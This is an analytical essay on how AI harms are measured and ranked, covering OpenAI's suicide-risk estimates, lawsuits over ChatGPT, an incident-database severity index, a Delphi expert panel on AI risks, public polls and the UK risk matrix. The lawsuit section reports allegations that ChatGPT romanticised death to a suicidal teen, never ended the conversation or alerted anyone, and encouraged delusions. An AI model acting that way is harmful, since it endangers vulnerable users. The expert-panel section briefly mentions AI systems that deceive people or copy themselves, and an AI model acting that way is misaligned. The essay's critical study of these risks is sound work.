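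OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially. One reason is that detecting something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users are planning suicide, and OpenAI's system flags 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 560,000 people. The system would flag about 1.2 million users, or 0.15%, but almost half would be false alarms, and it would miss 160,000 people who were planning suicide.

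A weekly figure is also hard to turn into a yearly one. The yearly number would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The true number is somewhere in between, but OpenAI's estimate doesn't narrow the range. That makes the estimate hard to compare with fraud losses, which the FBI counts by the year.

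OpenAI's May update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gave no new estimates of this kind. It described a new system of short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another, and reported better results in the company's own tests. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, for example, safe responses improved by 50%. Nobody outside the company can tell from this whether the 0.15% has gone up or down. Even a new figure might not help much, since OpenAI expects its methods to change and has warned that later measurements may not be comparable.

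### Distress and harm

Most of the 1.2 million people may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT. A product with hundreds of millions of users would have many conversations about suicide even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health, because some people who would have considered suicide anyway now tell a chatbot about it.

OpenAI's estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed these users. The estimate could be 1.2 million in a week when the chatbot persuaded 20,000 of them to call a helpline and made 5,000 others feel worse, and the same in a week when those two numbers were reversed.

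ChatGPT's role is clearer in cases of emotional attachment, because the attachment is to ChatGPT itself, but this doesn't establish how much harm it did. A man who talks to ChatGPT every evening may have stopped seeing his friends because of it, or he may already have been isolated.

The quality of the responses would be a better guide to harm than the number of users in distress. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update made responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm 65% less likely to fall short of its guidelines. But it didn't publish how often they fell short. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, and each of the 1.2 million users got one response a week, 42,000 of them would still get a bad one each week. If it fell from 1% to 0.35%, the number would be 4,200.

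Experts don't always agree on what a bad response is. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A bad response also doesn't necessarily hurt the reader, and a response that follows every guideline may not prevent a death.

### The lawsuits

Court cases provide something the percentages can't, which is a detailed account of what happened to one person. They have multiplied in 2026. These are the main ones against OpenAI:

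| Case | Brought by | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated proceeding in San Francisco | Families and individual users | 33 suits pending before one judge |
| Eight separate state suits | Attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | Pending since 14 October |
| Florida's suit | The state | Pending since June |
| Class action over children's data | A mother and her two children | Proposed on 13 October in a federal court |

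The count of 33 comes from Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the 33 concerns Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 at age 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he talked about suicide. A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules on defective products.

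OpenAI's defence in an earlier case shows how hard it is to establish the cause of a death. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI called the death of Adam Raine a tragedy but denied responsibility. The company argued that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

Risk factors are a good reason not to blame every such death on a chatbot, but a chatbot may still have contributed, since people already at risk are probably the ones a bad conversation could hurt most. In a single case, nobody can observe what the person would have done without the chatbot.

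The states' suits cover much more than suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, poor tax advice and the collection of children's data among the allegations. The states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. A court could probably decide that claim without working out how many people the products hurt. Some of the cases may also end without any finding on the facts, as the states' similar dispute with Meta did when they settled in August.

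The number of suits is a poor measure of how common the harm is. Suing takes money or a willing lawyer, as well as a record of the conversations, and many families may never find out that a relative had been confiding in a chatbot. Lawyers can also look for clients once a case becomes well known, so a rise from one year to the next may reflect publicity. The eight state suits share lawyers and large identical passages, and are better counted as one action than as eight separate findings.

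### Ranking harms from an incident database

Incident databases collect cases like these, along with many less serious ones. Most of the cases come from public reports, so the kinds that interest journalists are overrepresented. The databases usually include a lawsuit over a death but almost never a $300 scam. The FBI labelled more than 22,000 complaints as AI-related in one year, far more than the number of published cases in the large incident databases.

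Researchers have still tried to rank harms with this kind of data. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses 816 expert annotations of cases from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation gives the kind of harm and the group it affected, such as workers or users.

The annotations have no severity scores. Vei and colleagues think that people can agree more easily on an order of severity than on exact numbers, so they used ordinal data. They ranked nine affected groups from 1 to 9:

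1. Artists and content creators
2. Subjects
3. Businesses
4. Investors
5. Workers
6. Users
7. Vulnerable groups
8. Government and the public sector
9. The general public

They chose this order as an illustration, and others who use the method can replace it. Under this order, for instance, a harm to the general public counts as more severe than the same kind of harm to a vulnerable group.

Their measure is based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe how unequally income is distributed. For each kind of harm, Vei and colleagues work out what share of the annotations falls on each group. They plot the groups' ranks against the running total of these shares and take the area under the curve as the score. With nine groups, the area comes to:

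score = (average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) ÷ 9

These are some of the results. The last column shows what happens if the order of the groups is reversed:

| Kind of harm | Score | Average rank | Score with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 8.2 | 0.15 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.47 |
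| Financial and business | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.49 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and need urgent attention. Psychological harm has the same score as physical harm to two decimal places, although they don't mention it in their summary of the findings.

The score is an average of the ranks that the researchers gave to the affected groups, so "concentrated" is a misleading word for what it measures. A harm that fell entirely on artists would be as concentrated as possible but score only 0.06, while one spread evenly over all nine groups would score 0.5. Political harms come first largely because they affect the government and the general public, which the researchers ranked highest.

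The score also doesn't account for how many incidents there are or how bad each one is. A kind of harm with ten cases can rank above one with ten thousand, and a loss of $50 counts as much as a loss of $5 million. Financial harm ranks last by this score, although Americans reported more than $20 billion in losses to the FBI in one year.

Vei and colleagues tested how much the order of the groups matters. When they randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the ranking of harms hardly changed. This only shows that small disagreements about the order don't matter much, because reversing the whole list would take 36 such swaps. They also calculated the lowest and highest scores that any order could produce, which were 0.13 and 0.86 for both political and physical harms.

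In another test, they randomly deleted up to 80% of the annotations, and political harm still ranked highest. They concluded that policymakers can rely on the ranking even when the data are incomplete. That holds if the missing cases are like the ones in the database, but they probably aren't, because some kinds of incident are much more likely to make the news.

Suppose that 1,000 incidents of some kind happen. The victims are users (rank 6) in 800 of them and the general public (rank 9) in the other 200, so the average rank is 6.6 and the score is 0.68. Deleting 80% at random would leave about 160 incidents that affect users and 40 that affect the general public, and the score would stay the same. But if journalists report 5% of the incidents that affect users and half of those that affect the general public, the database will contain 40 of the first kind and 100 of the second. The average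 rank then rises to 8.1 and the score to 0.85, as high as political harm in the study, although the actual harm is the same.

A fairer test would delete the annotations unevenly, for example by removing most of the cases that affected the general public, and check whether the ranking changed. It still couldn't account for cases that were never recorded in the database.

### What hacking tests have that these records lack

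AISI can test models from different developers on the same cyber range before release and compare how far they get. Some tests exist for consumer harms, but their results are harder to compare across developers. OpenAI tested its October 2025 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 91% of the responses complied with its guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the test, so a competitor's 91% on a different test could mean something different. OpenAI also chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% of responses that didn't comply isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

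More fundamentally, these tests measure what the model writes, but the harm depends on what happens to the reader. A cyber range has less of this problem because the target computer is part of the test. For fraud, testers could measure harm more directly by sending consenting participants messages written by a model and by human scammers, then comparing how many people each kind fooled.

Calculating a rate of harm also requires knowing how many people were exposed. A product that harms 100 of its 10,000 users is far more dangerous than one that harms 100 of 100 million. Nobody knows how many people have received scam messages or calls made with the help of AI. Chatbot developers know how many accounts they have, but not necessarily who uses them. OpenAI's three estimates don't separate children from adults, and the states accuse the company of doing too little to find out which users are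 children. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm for children without knowing how many of them use the product.

The hardest thing to get is a control group of similar people who didn't use the chatbot or used a different version. Researchers can randomly assign a few hundred volunteers to use a chatbot or not, and measure common outcomes such as loneliness. Studying rare outcomes takes far more people. Suppose that 0.15% of people plan suicide in a given week and a chatbot raises this to 0.18%. A trial would need about 287,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of significance. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 240,000 more people planning suicide each week.

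Only a large developer has enough users for such an experiment, and no ethics board would let it give half of them a version it believed to be worse. But it could release a planned update to a random half of its users a few weeks early and compare the two groups. The results would be better evidence than anything in the complaint records, but the developer would still have to find out how users were doing outside the chat. If it only counted worrying messages, an update that made people less willing to confide in the chatbot would look like an improvement in their mental health.

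## What expert panels and the public put first

Most AI risks have no test like a cyber range and leave no countable record. For example, there are no figures for last year's losses from the race between AI companies. To rank such risks alongside fraud and hacking, researchers usually ask experts to estimate them.

One expert is rarely enough to rank these harms, because a specialist in malware may know little about job losses. But if a group of experts meets and the most famous one speaks first, the others may keep their doubts to themselves.

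### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method during the Cold War to get around this. Each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts can change their answers. The process repeats for several rounds.

Some disagreement disappears because it came from people understanding a question differently, and the written reasons help explain what remains. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert moved governments and regulators up to "highly responsible" for AI that works worse for some groups, reasoning that only they can set binding standards. Another kept them at "minimally responsible" for fraud, comparing blaming a regulator for scams to blaming a judge for crimes. Agreement in a late round doesn't prove the experts are right,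 since people may also move toward the middle simply because others are there.

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, the written comments, and a language model's summary of those comments.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance of an outcome such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A single rating would not have distinguished an expert who was sure of substantial harm from one who expected either almost nothing or a disaster.

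They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments kept their existing practices but added no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The top five

These risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for that chance |
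|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. "Competitive dynamics" is the race that may push companies and states to release unsafe systems. "False information" means falsehoods that AI produces by accident, and deliberate disinformation has its own entry.

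The means are too close to rank these five risks reliably. False information would have tied for first if every expert who rated it had moved five of their 100 points up one level. Between 68 and 120 experts claimed expertise in each risk, so a slightly different panel could easily have produced a different order. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap, and all five include 17% and 18%. These intervals measure how much the average might change with other experts of the same kind, but not how far such experts might be wrong.

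Fraud and loss of privacy ranked outside the top five. Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and unsafe use in a medical emergency, ranked 20th. The panel gave each of the three a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe, assuming pragmatic mitigations.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 chances were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the 18 risks all described the same few events, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel about this combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high, because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

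### How the mean works

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, gives the formula for mean severity. Multiply each level's number by its probability and add up the results:

mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Here are two risks with the same mean. The figures for risk A are MIT FutureTech's own example:

| Level | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
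| 1 Negligible | 20% | 45% |
| 2 Minor | 30% | 5% |
| 3 Substantial | 30% | 15% |
| 4 Severe | 15% | 20% |
| 5 Catastrophic | 5% | 15% |
| Mean severity | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Chance of substantial harm or worse | 50% | 50% |

The sum is 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 2.55 for risk A and 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 2.55 for risk B. The totals are equal even though risk B is three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, because it is also more than twice as likely to do almost nothing.

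MIT FutureTech's chart plots mean severity against the chance of substantial harm or worse, so it would put A and B at the same point. The mean counts a catastrophe as only one level worse than severe harm, and the other measure counts the two the same. Using the mean therefore involves an unstated judgment about how much weight rare disasters deserve.

The ranking changes when harms are ordered by chance of catastrophe instead of mean severity. Competitive dynamics, which ties for first by mean severity, falls behind weapons and power centralization. False information falls from fifth to seventh at best, because AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) overtake it. Experts apparently expected false information to do a lot of substantial or severe damage but not often to be catastrophic.

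On the project's website, MIT's *Severity Rankings* sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe by default, but readers can sort by the mean instead. It describes the bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", which is misleading because the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average of the points that experts put on that level. Few of them may have thought a catastrophe was the most likely outcome.

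### With mitigations

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chances of catastrophe changed less evenly:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

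Competitive dynamics drops well down the list. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) are now among the five risks most likely to cause a catastrophe. A government would therefore start with a different list depending on whether it wants to know which risks remain after ordinary efforts or what happens if it does nothing.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that the biggest risks may have fallen most because they are easier to reduce, because work on them is already under way, or because they started higher and had further to fall. The study can't separate these explanations. A higher starting point can't fully explain the pattern, since power centralization started slightly higher than competitive dynamics and fell less. The scenario may also explain some of the difference. If every company makes a sensible effort at safety, companies are already racing less, so experts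 may have been assuming part of the solution.

Environmental harm's rise in the ranking is less certain than the table's other changes, because only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the smallest group for any risk.

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they worried that a specific policy or budget would tie the answers to details that experts disagreed about. They accept the drawback that one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law. One panelist objected to the phrase "cost-effective" and pointed out that nuclear safety doesn't work that way. Another noticed that their estimates had moved by about five percentage points and wondered how much of this came from a habit of choosing round numbers. If many experts lowered all their estimates by a similar amount, the comparison is of little use for identifying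 which risks respond best to effort.

### Severity and concern

At the end, all 272 experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts, tied at 21.6%.

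If every expert had chosen three risks, an average of 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each risk. The most frequently chosen risk got about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out. Saeri and colleagues call the result dispersion rather than consensus.

Overreliance came eighth on this list, 12 places higher than by severity. Everyone could vote on every risk this time, so non-specialists may have been thinking of recent news. Experts may also have cared about something the severity scale doesn't capture. For overreliance, an obvious candidate is psychological injury, which has no column in the scale. One expert who chose overreliance feared a slow loss of judgement in healthcare, education and government that would be very hard to reverse, and such a loss is difficult to express in deaths or dollars by 2030.

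Where harmful chatbot conversations rank depends heavily on the question asked. Hacking, or at least the category that combines it with weapons, ranks near the top either way.

### Who was on the panel

To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 (20%) took part. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. About 79% of the panelists who gave their region were from North America or Europe, 68% were men, and only nine people worked at a frontier AI company.

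People who study AI risk and agree to answer three rounds of questions about it may be more worried than other experts. Rating only their own specialities could add to this, because someone who has studied bioweapons for ten years probably finds them more alarming than most people do. These effects might raise all 24 estimates without changing their order much. But if specialists in misalignment exaggerate more than specialists in fraud, the order would change too.

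Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases but reply that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. That is a good reason to use specialists, but if a random part of the panel had rated risks outside their field, the researchers could have checked whether specialists were more pessimistic.

Many of the panelists also co-wrote the paper. Its authors include Malcolm Murray, Simon Mylius, Marta Ziosi, Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman, whose work on risk models, harm scales and risk management covers much of the same ground. Agreement between that work and the panel is therefore not independent confirmation. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it didn't influence the results.

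### Overlapping categories

According to the paper's supplement, the categories were meant to be mutually exclusive because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. But a footnote in the main text says that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap, and that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The footnote is more convincing, so two of the top three categories may partly reflect the same fears.

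Overlap between entries can also lower a harm's rank. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are separate entries that together got 43.7% of the panel's top-three choices, a figure that double-counts experts who chose both. A merged entry would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks unless more than about three-quarters of the experts who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation.

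The panel's views on harmful chatbot conversations are spread across several entries. One panelist expected more suicides, particularly among young people, as more of them use AI as a therapist. That comment appears under "loss of human agency", although the definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence. Another expert mentioned deaths under "toxic content". Fraud, by contrast, is grouped with plagiarism and humiliating sexual images in a single entry.

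Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad to limit the panel's work, because the panel already had to rate the risks under two scenarios, as well as the exposure of different industries and the responsibilities of different groups. Saeri and colleagues suggest splitting the highest-priority risks in follow-up studies, and it seems right to do that after the broad ranking.

### What the experts were estimating

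Several panelists questioned what counted as harm from AI. One gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works badly for some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. Should the researchers count all of those deaths, or compare them with what would happen under another test that the same patients might not be able to afford? Vasco Grilo raised a related doubt in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the post in which Slattery (2026), one of the study's lead researchers, announced the results. If the probabilities would be much the same for all sources of risk, AI may not have increased the danger, and people may just associate it with everything because it is becoming part of everything.

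This is the problem of marginal risk again. It could affect the ranking as well as the totals, because fraud and inequality existed long before AI, whereas the risk of an AI system copying itself is new.

Another panelist objected that the scale counts losses but not gains. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion and the harm would reach the catastrophic threshold, even if everyone else became much richer.

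Experts also disagreed about whether some catastrophes had already happened. One expert put the catastrophic threshold for fraud at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years, and claimed that AI scams had already passed it. Recorded American losses are far lower, even with the Consumer Federation of America's adjustment for unreported losses, though worldwide losses could still be above $20 billion. This expert doubted that even expensive measures would bring losses back under the threshold, but the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic fraud with mitigations was below 10%.

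Averages can hide such splits. Suppose 7 of 70 experts think a risk is already catastrophic and give that level 100%, while the other 63 give it 2%. The average is 11.8%, though no expert gave that figure. Saeri and colleagues report that experts' severity ratings differed most on the chance of catastrophe, so it would be useful to add the median or the full spread to the headline numbers.

They defend the scale as the best they could find for comparing so many kinds of harm, and say the results summarize what experts believe rather than real-world frequencies. They also admit that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks above or below 10%. The count of 18 risks is therefore less reliable than the finding that experts took several very different risks seriously.

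### The gap from forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, people estimate the chances of future events and often try to persuade each other. In the tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite, forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

Different definitions of catastrophe explain at least part of the gap. One of the tournaments required 800 million deaths. The Delphi study set its death threshold at one million and also counted economic losses, so an AI failure that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would be a catastrophe under its definition but not under that tournament's.

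Who the panelists are may also explain some of this. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme events a much higher probability than superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. The superforecasters' lower estimates aren't necessarily better, because a good record on elections and wars doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. But most members of the Delphi panel have no forecasting record to check.

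Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. They cite a question on the website Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question is closer to their definition, but 1,000 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. Agreement within an order of magnitude would also allow a true figure of 2% where the panel estimated 20%.

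They also argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and cite American guidelines for dams among their examples. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, concludes that such risks require much stronger measures. The comparison with dams is a little unfair, because engineers can base their estimates on a dam's structure and on the history of similar dams. Still, if the panel's highest estimates were ten times too high, the chance would be about 2% in five years, and few people would want to live below a dam that was that likely to fail. The case for doing more would therefore hold even if the estimates were far off, though the ranking of one risk above another is much more sensitive to such errors.

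The panel also did not estimate what any particular measure would achieve or cost. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a moderate risk that is easy to reduce may deserve attention before a worse one that nobody knows how to reduce. The EPA's science advisers made much the same point in 1990.

The panel finished in November 2025, five months before a model first completed The Last Ones, AISI's cyber range. A panel answering today might rate cyberattacks differently.

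### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. Companies that supply computing power and data were among the least vulnerable.

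The panel agreed most on the highest ratings, reaching consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The panel judged finance to be highly exposed to fraud, and healthcare to privacy breaches and overreliance.

The experts argued more about responsibility. One compared AI to a knife and said users should answer for how they use it, because a maker who had to prevent every crime would end up selling blunt knives. Another compared it to social media, where individuals share false stories but platforms are the best place to intervene. As Saeri and colleagues recognise, more data wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should act rather than what happens.

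### What the public puts first

The public ranks fraud much higher among AI harms than expert panels do. The pollster JL Partners surveyed more than 3,000 Americans between December 2025 and February 2026, and 37% put AI-powered fraud among their top three concerns, more than any other issue (*America's AI Fears Exposed*, 2026). Political bias in AI was a top-three concern for 18%.

Fraud wasn't among the five concerns that the expert panel most often put in their top three, so at most 21.6% of the experts chose it. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the share for each concern depends on the number of options. If everyone picks three from a list of 24, each concern gets 12.5% on average, but with a list of 12 it would get 25%. The rankings are easier to compare, though they also depend on which options the pollster listed.

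The two groups may also have been answering different questions. The Delphi panel was estimating damage across the world over five years, while the public may have been reporting personal worries. A retired teacher who gets a suspicious call every week has good reason to worry about fraud, even without believing it is the greatest danger to society. Both answers can be reasonable, and the public's may be more useful to a consumer protection agency.

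### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have studied such differences since the 1970s. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic described how people judge dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two groups of characteristics explained much of the pattern. The first was dread, which includes fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and a feeling of having no control. The second was unfamiliarity. People were uneasy about hazards that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The more dread a hazard aroused, the higher people rated its risk and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

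Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. In a comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts considered X-rays riskier than the League members did, ranking them 7th compared with 22nd.

Fraud led the JL Partners poll, although this reasoning suggests that the public would most fear runaway systems and engineered diseases, which are new, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Fraud is old and rarely kills anyone. Experts, rather than the public, put dangerous capabilities and weapons near the top.

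AI fraud may feel unfamiliar because a cloned voice is new and hard to detect. People may also worry more about things that have happened to someone they know. The experts had no yearly death count for most AI risks, so their ratings may also reflect dread. Or they may have considered unlikely but severe outcomes more carefully than the public does. A ranking alone doesn't show whether concern about a rare disaster is informed or just ordinary fear.

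Slovic didn't treat the public's view as a mistake. People often care about whether a risk is voluntary, whether it is fair and whether future generations will suffer, which a count of deaths leaves out. Unlike a patient who agrees to an X-ray, a parent doesn't consent when a scammer clones their daughter's voice. Someone who ranks harms for a government could reasonably give these concerns some weight, but they would be a poor reason to change the estimate of how much money people lose.

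### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested some critics' claim that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

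Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random and registered their plans in advance, this is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI risks. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms to begin with, which fits the poll on fraud.

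The survey is weaker evidence about governments and newspapers. Reading a few headlines in a survey is different from seeing years of coverage. People can also worry about many harms at once, while a parliament has limited time and a safety institute has limited staff. A minister can be equally concerned about chatbots and cyberattacks but have time for only one bill. To find out whether catastrophic risks crowd out consumer harms in government, researchers would have to look at budgets, hearings and laws.

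## Combining severity and likelihood into an order

A minister with time for only one bill needs a ranking of harms, which requires combining estimates of their severity and likelihood. People mostly do this with a risk matrix, by calculating expected losses, or by scoring each harm on several criteria and adding up the weighted scores. The same harms can rank differently depending on the method.

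### The UK's risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The UK government uses one for its list of possible national emergencies. These are the levels in the *National Risk Register* (2025), with two of its measures of impact:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
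| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

To place a risk in a cell, the department responsible for it describes a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible scenario after highly unlikely ones are excluded. It then estimates the chance of that scenario happening at least once, over two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Officials also score the scenario's damage on seven dimensions, such as human welfare and essential services, and combine these into one impact score.

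In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which accompanied the latest edition in July, the UK government gives cyberattacks a moderate impact (3) and a likelihood of 5% to 25% (4), the same as in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that new entries for attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems have the same scores. For an attack on a data centre, a moderate impact means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

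AI has no cell of its own in the matrix. The government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency, and covers it in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*. When an MP asked in February whether the next register would include the risk of people losing control of AI, the minister pointed to this classification (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI can still change where other risks sit in the matrix, because officials have to consider how it affects them. According to the 2026 guide, AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

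Fraud is also on the chronic list, so the UK doesn't place hacking and fraud on the same grid. The government keeps chronic problems off the grid because, it says, estimates of probability and impact work less well for lasting, systemic problems. *Risk assessment methodology*, published for the 2023 edition, explains that the government removed serious and organised crime from the register, and puts the cost of such crime at £37 billion a year or more. That would earn the top score for both likelihood and economic cost, a cell that is empty in the 2026 matrix. Leaving chronic problems out makes sense for planning emergency responses, which can do little about fraud, but it means the matrix is not a list of the country's biggest problems.

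Some of the rules also affect where cyberattacks appear on the matrix. The government assesses the likelihood of attacks over two years, but floods over five, because threats from people change quickly. If the danger stays constant, a 10% chance over two years is about a 23% chance over five, so an attack is more likely than a flood with the same percentage. In 2025, the government also combined several cyberattack scenarios into one entry to protect sensitive information, and plotted their average scores. An attack with an impact of 5 and another with an impact of 1 would appear as a single entry with an impact of 3. Officials also set aside highly unlikely versions of each risk, so the matrix can leave out much of the tail risk.

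### What a cell hides

Suppose a cell covers yearly likelihoods of 10% to 30% and losses of $100 million to $10 billion. The smallest expected loss in the cell is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. The largest is 30% of $10 billion, or $3 billion. Two risks with the same rating can therefore differ in expected loss by a factor of 300.

A neighbouring cell might cover the same range of losses at likelihoods above 30% and have a higher rating. A 35% chance of losing $200 million would fall in that cell, with an expected loss of $70 million. A 25% chance of losing $8 billion would stay in the lower-rated cell, although its expected loss is $2 billion. A team that started with the higher-rated cell would address the much smaller risk first.

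The best-known criticism of such errors is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox argued that matrices were popular in fields from terrorism to highway construction, but few researchers had rigorously checked whether they improved decisions. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of a matrix from a US military standard that puts two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

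Matrices do particularly badly when the likely risks are the mild ones and the severe risks are rare. Here is a version of one of Cox's examples with new numbers. A simple matrix counts a chance above 50% as high and a loss above $50 million as high. A risk is "medium" if one of the two is high, and "low" if neither is:

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
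| B | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| C | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |

Risk C has the lowest rating but more than twice the expected loss of the others. Fraud and hacking roughly follow this pattern, since scams are common and mostly small, while a disastrous cyberattack would be rare. A matrix is therefore a poor tool for comparing them.

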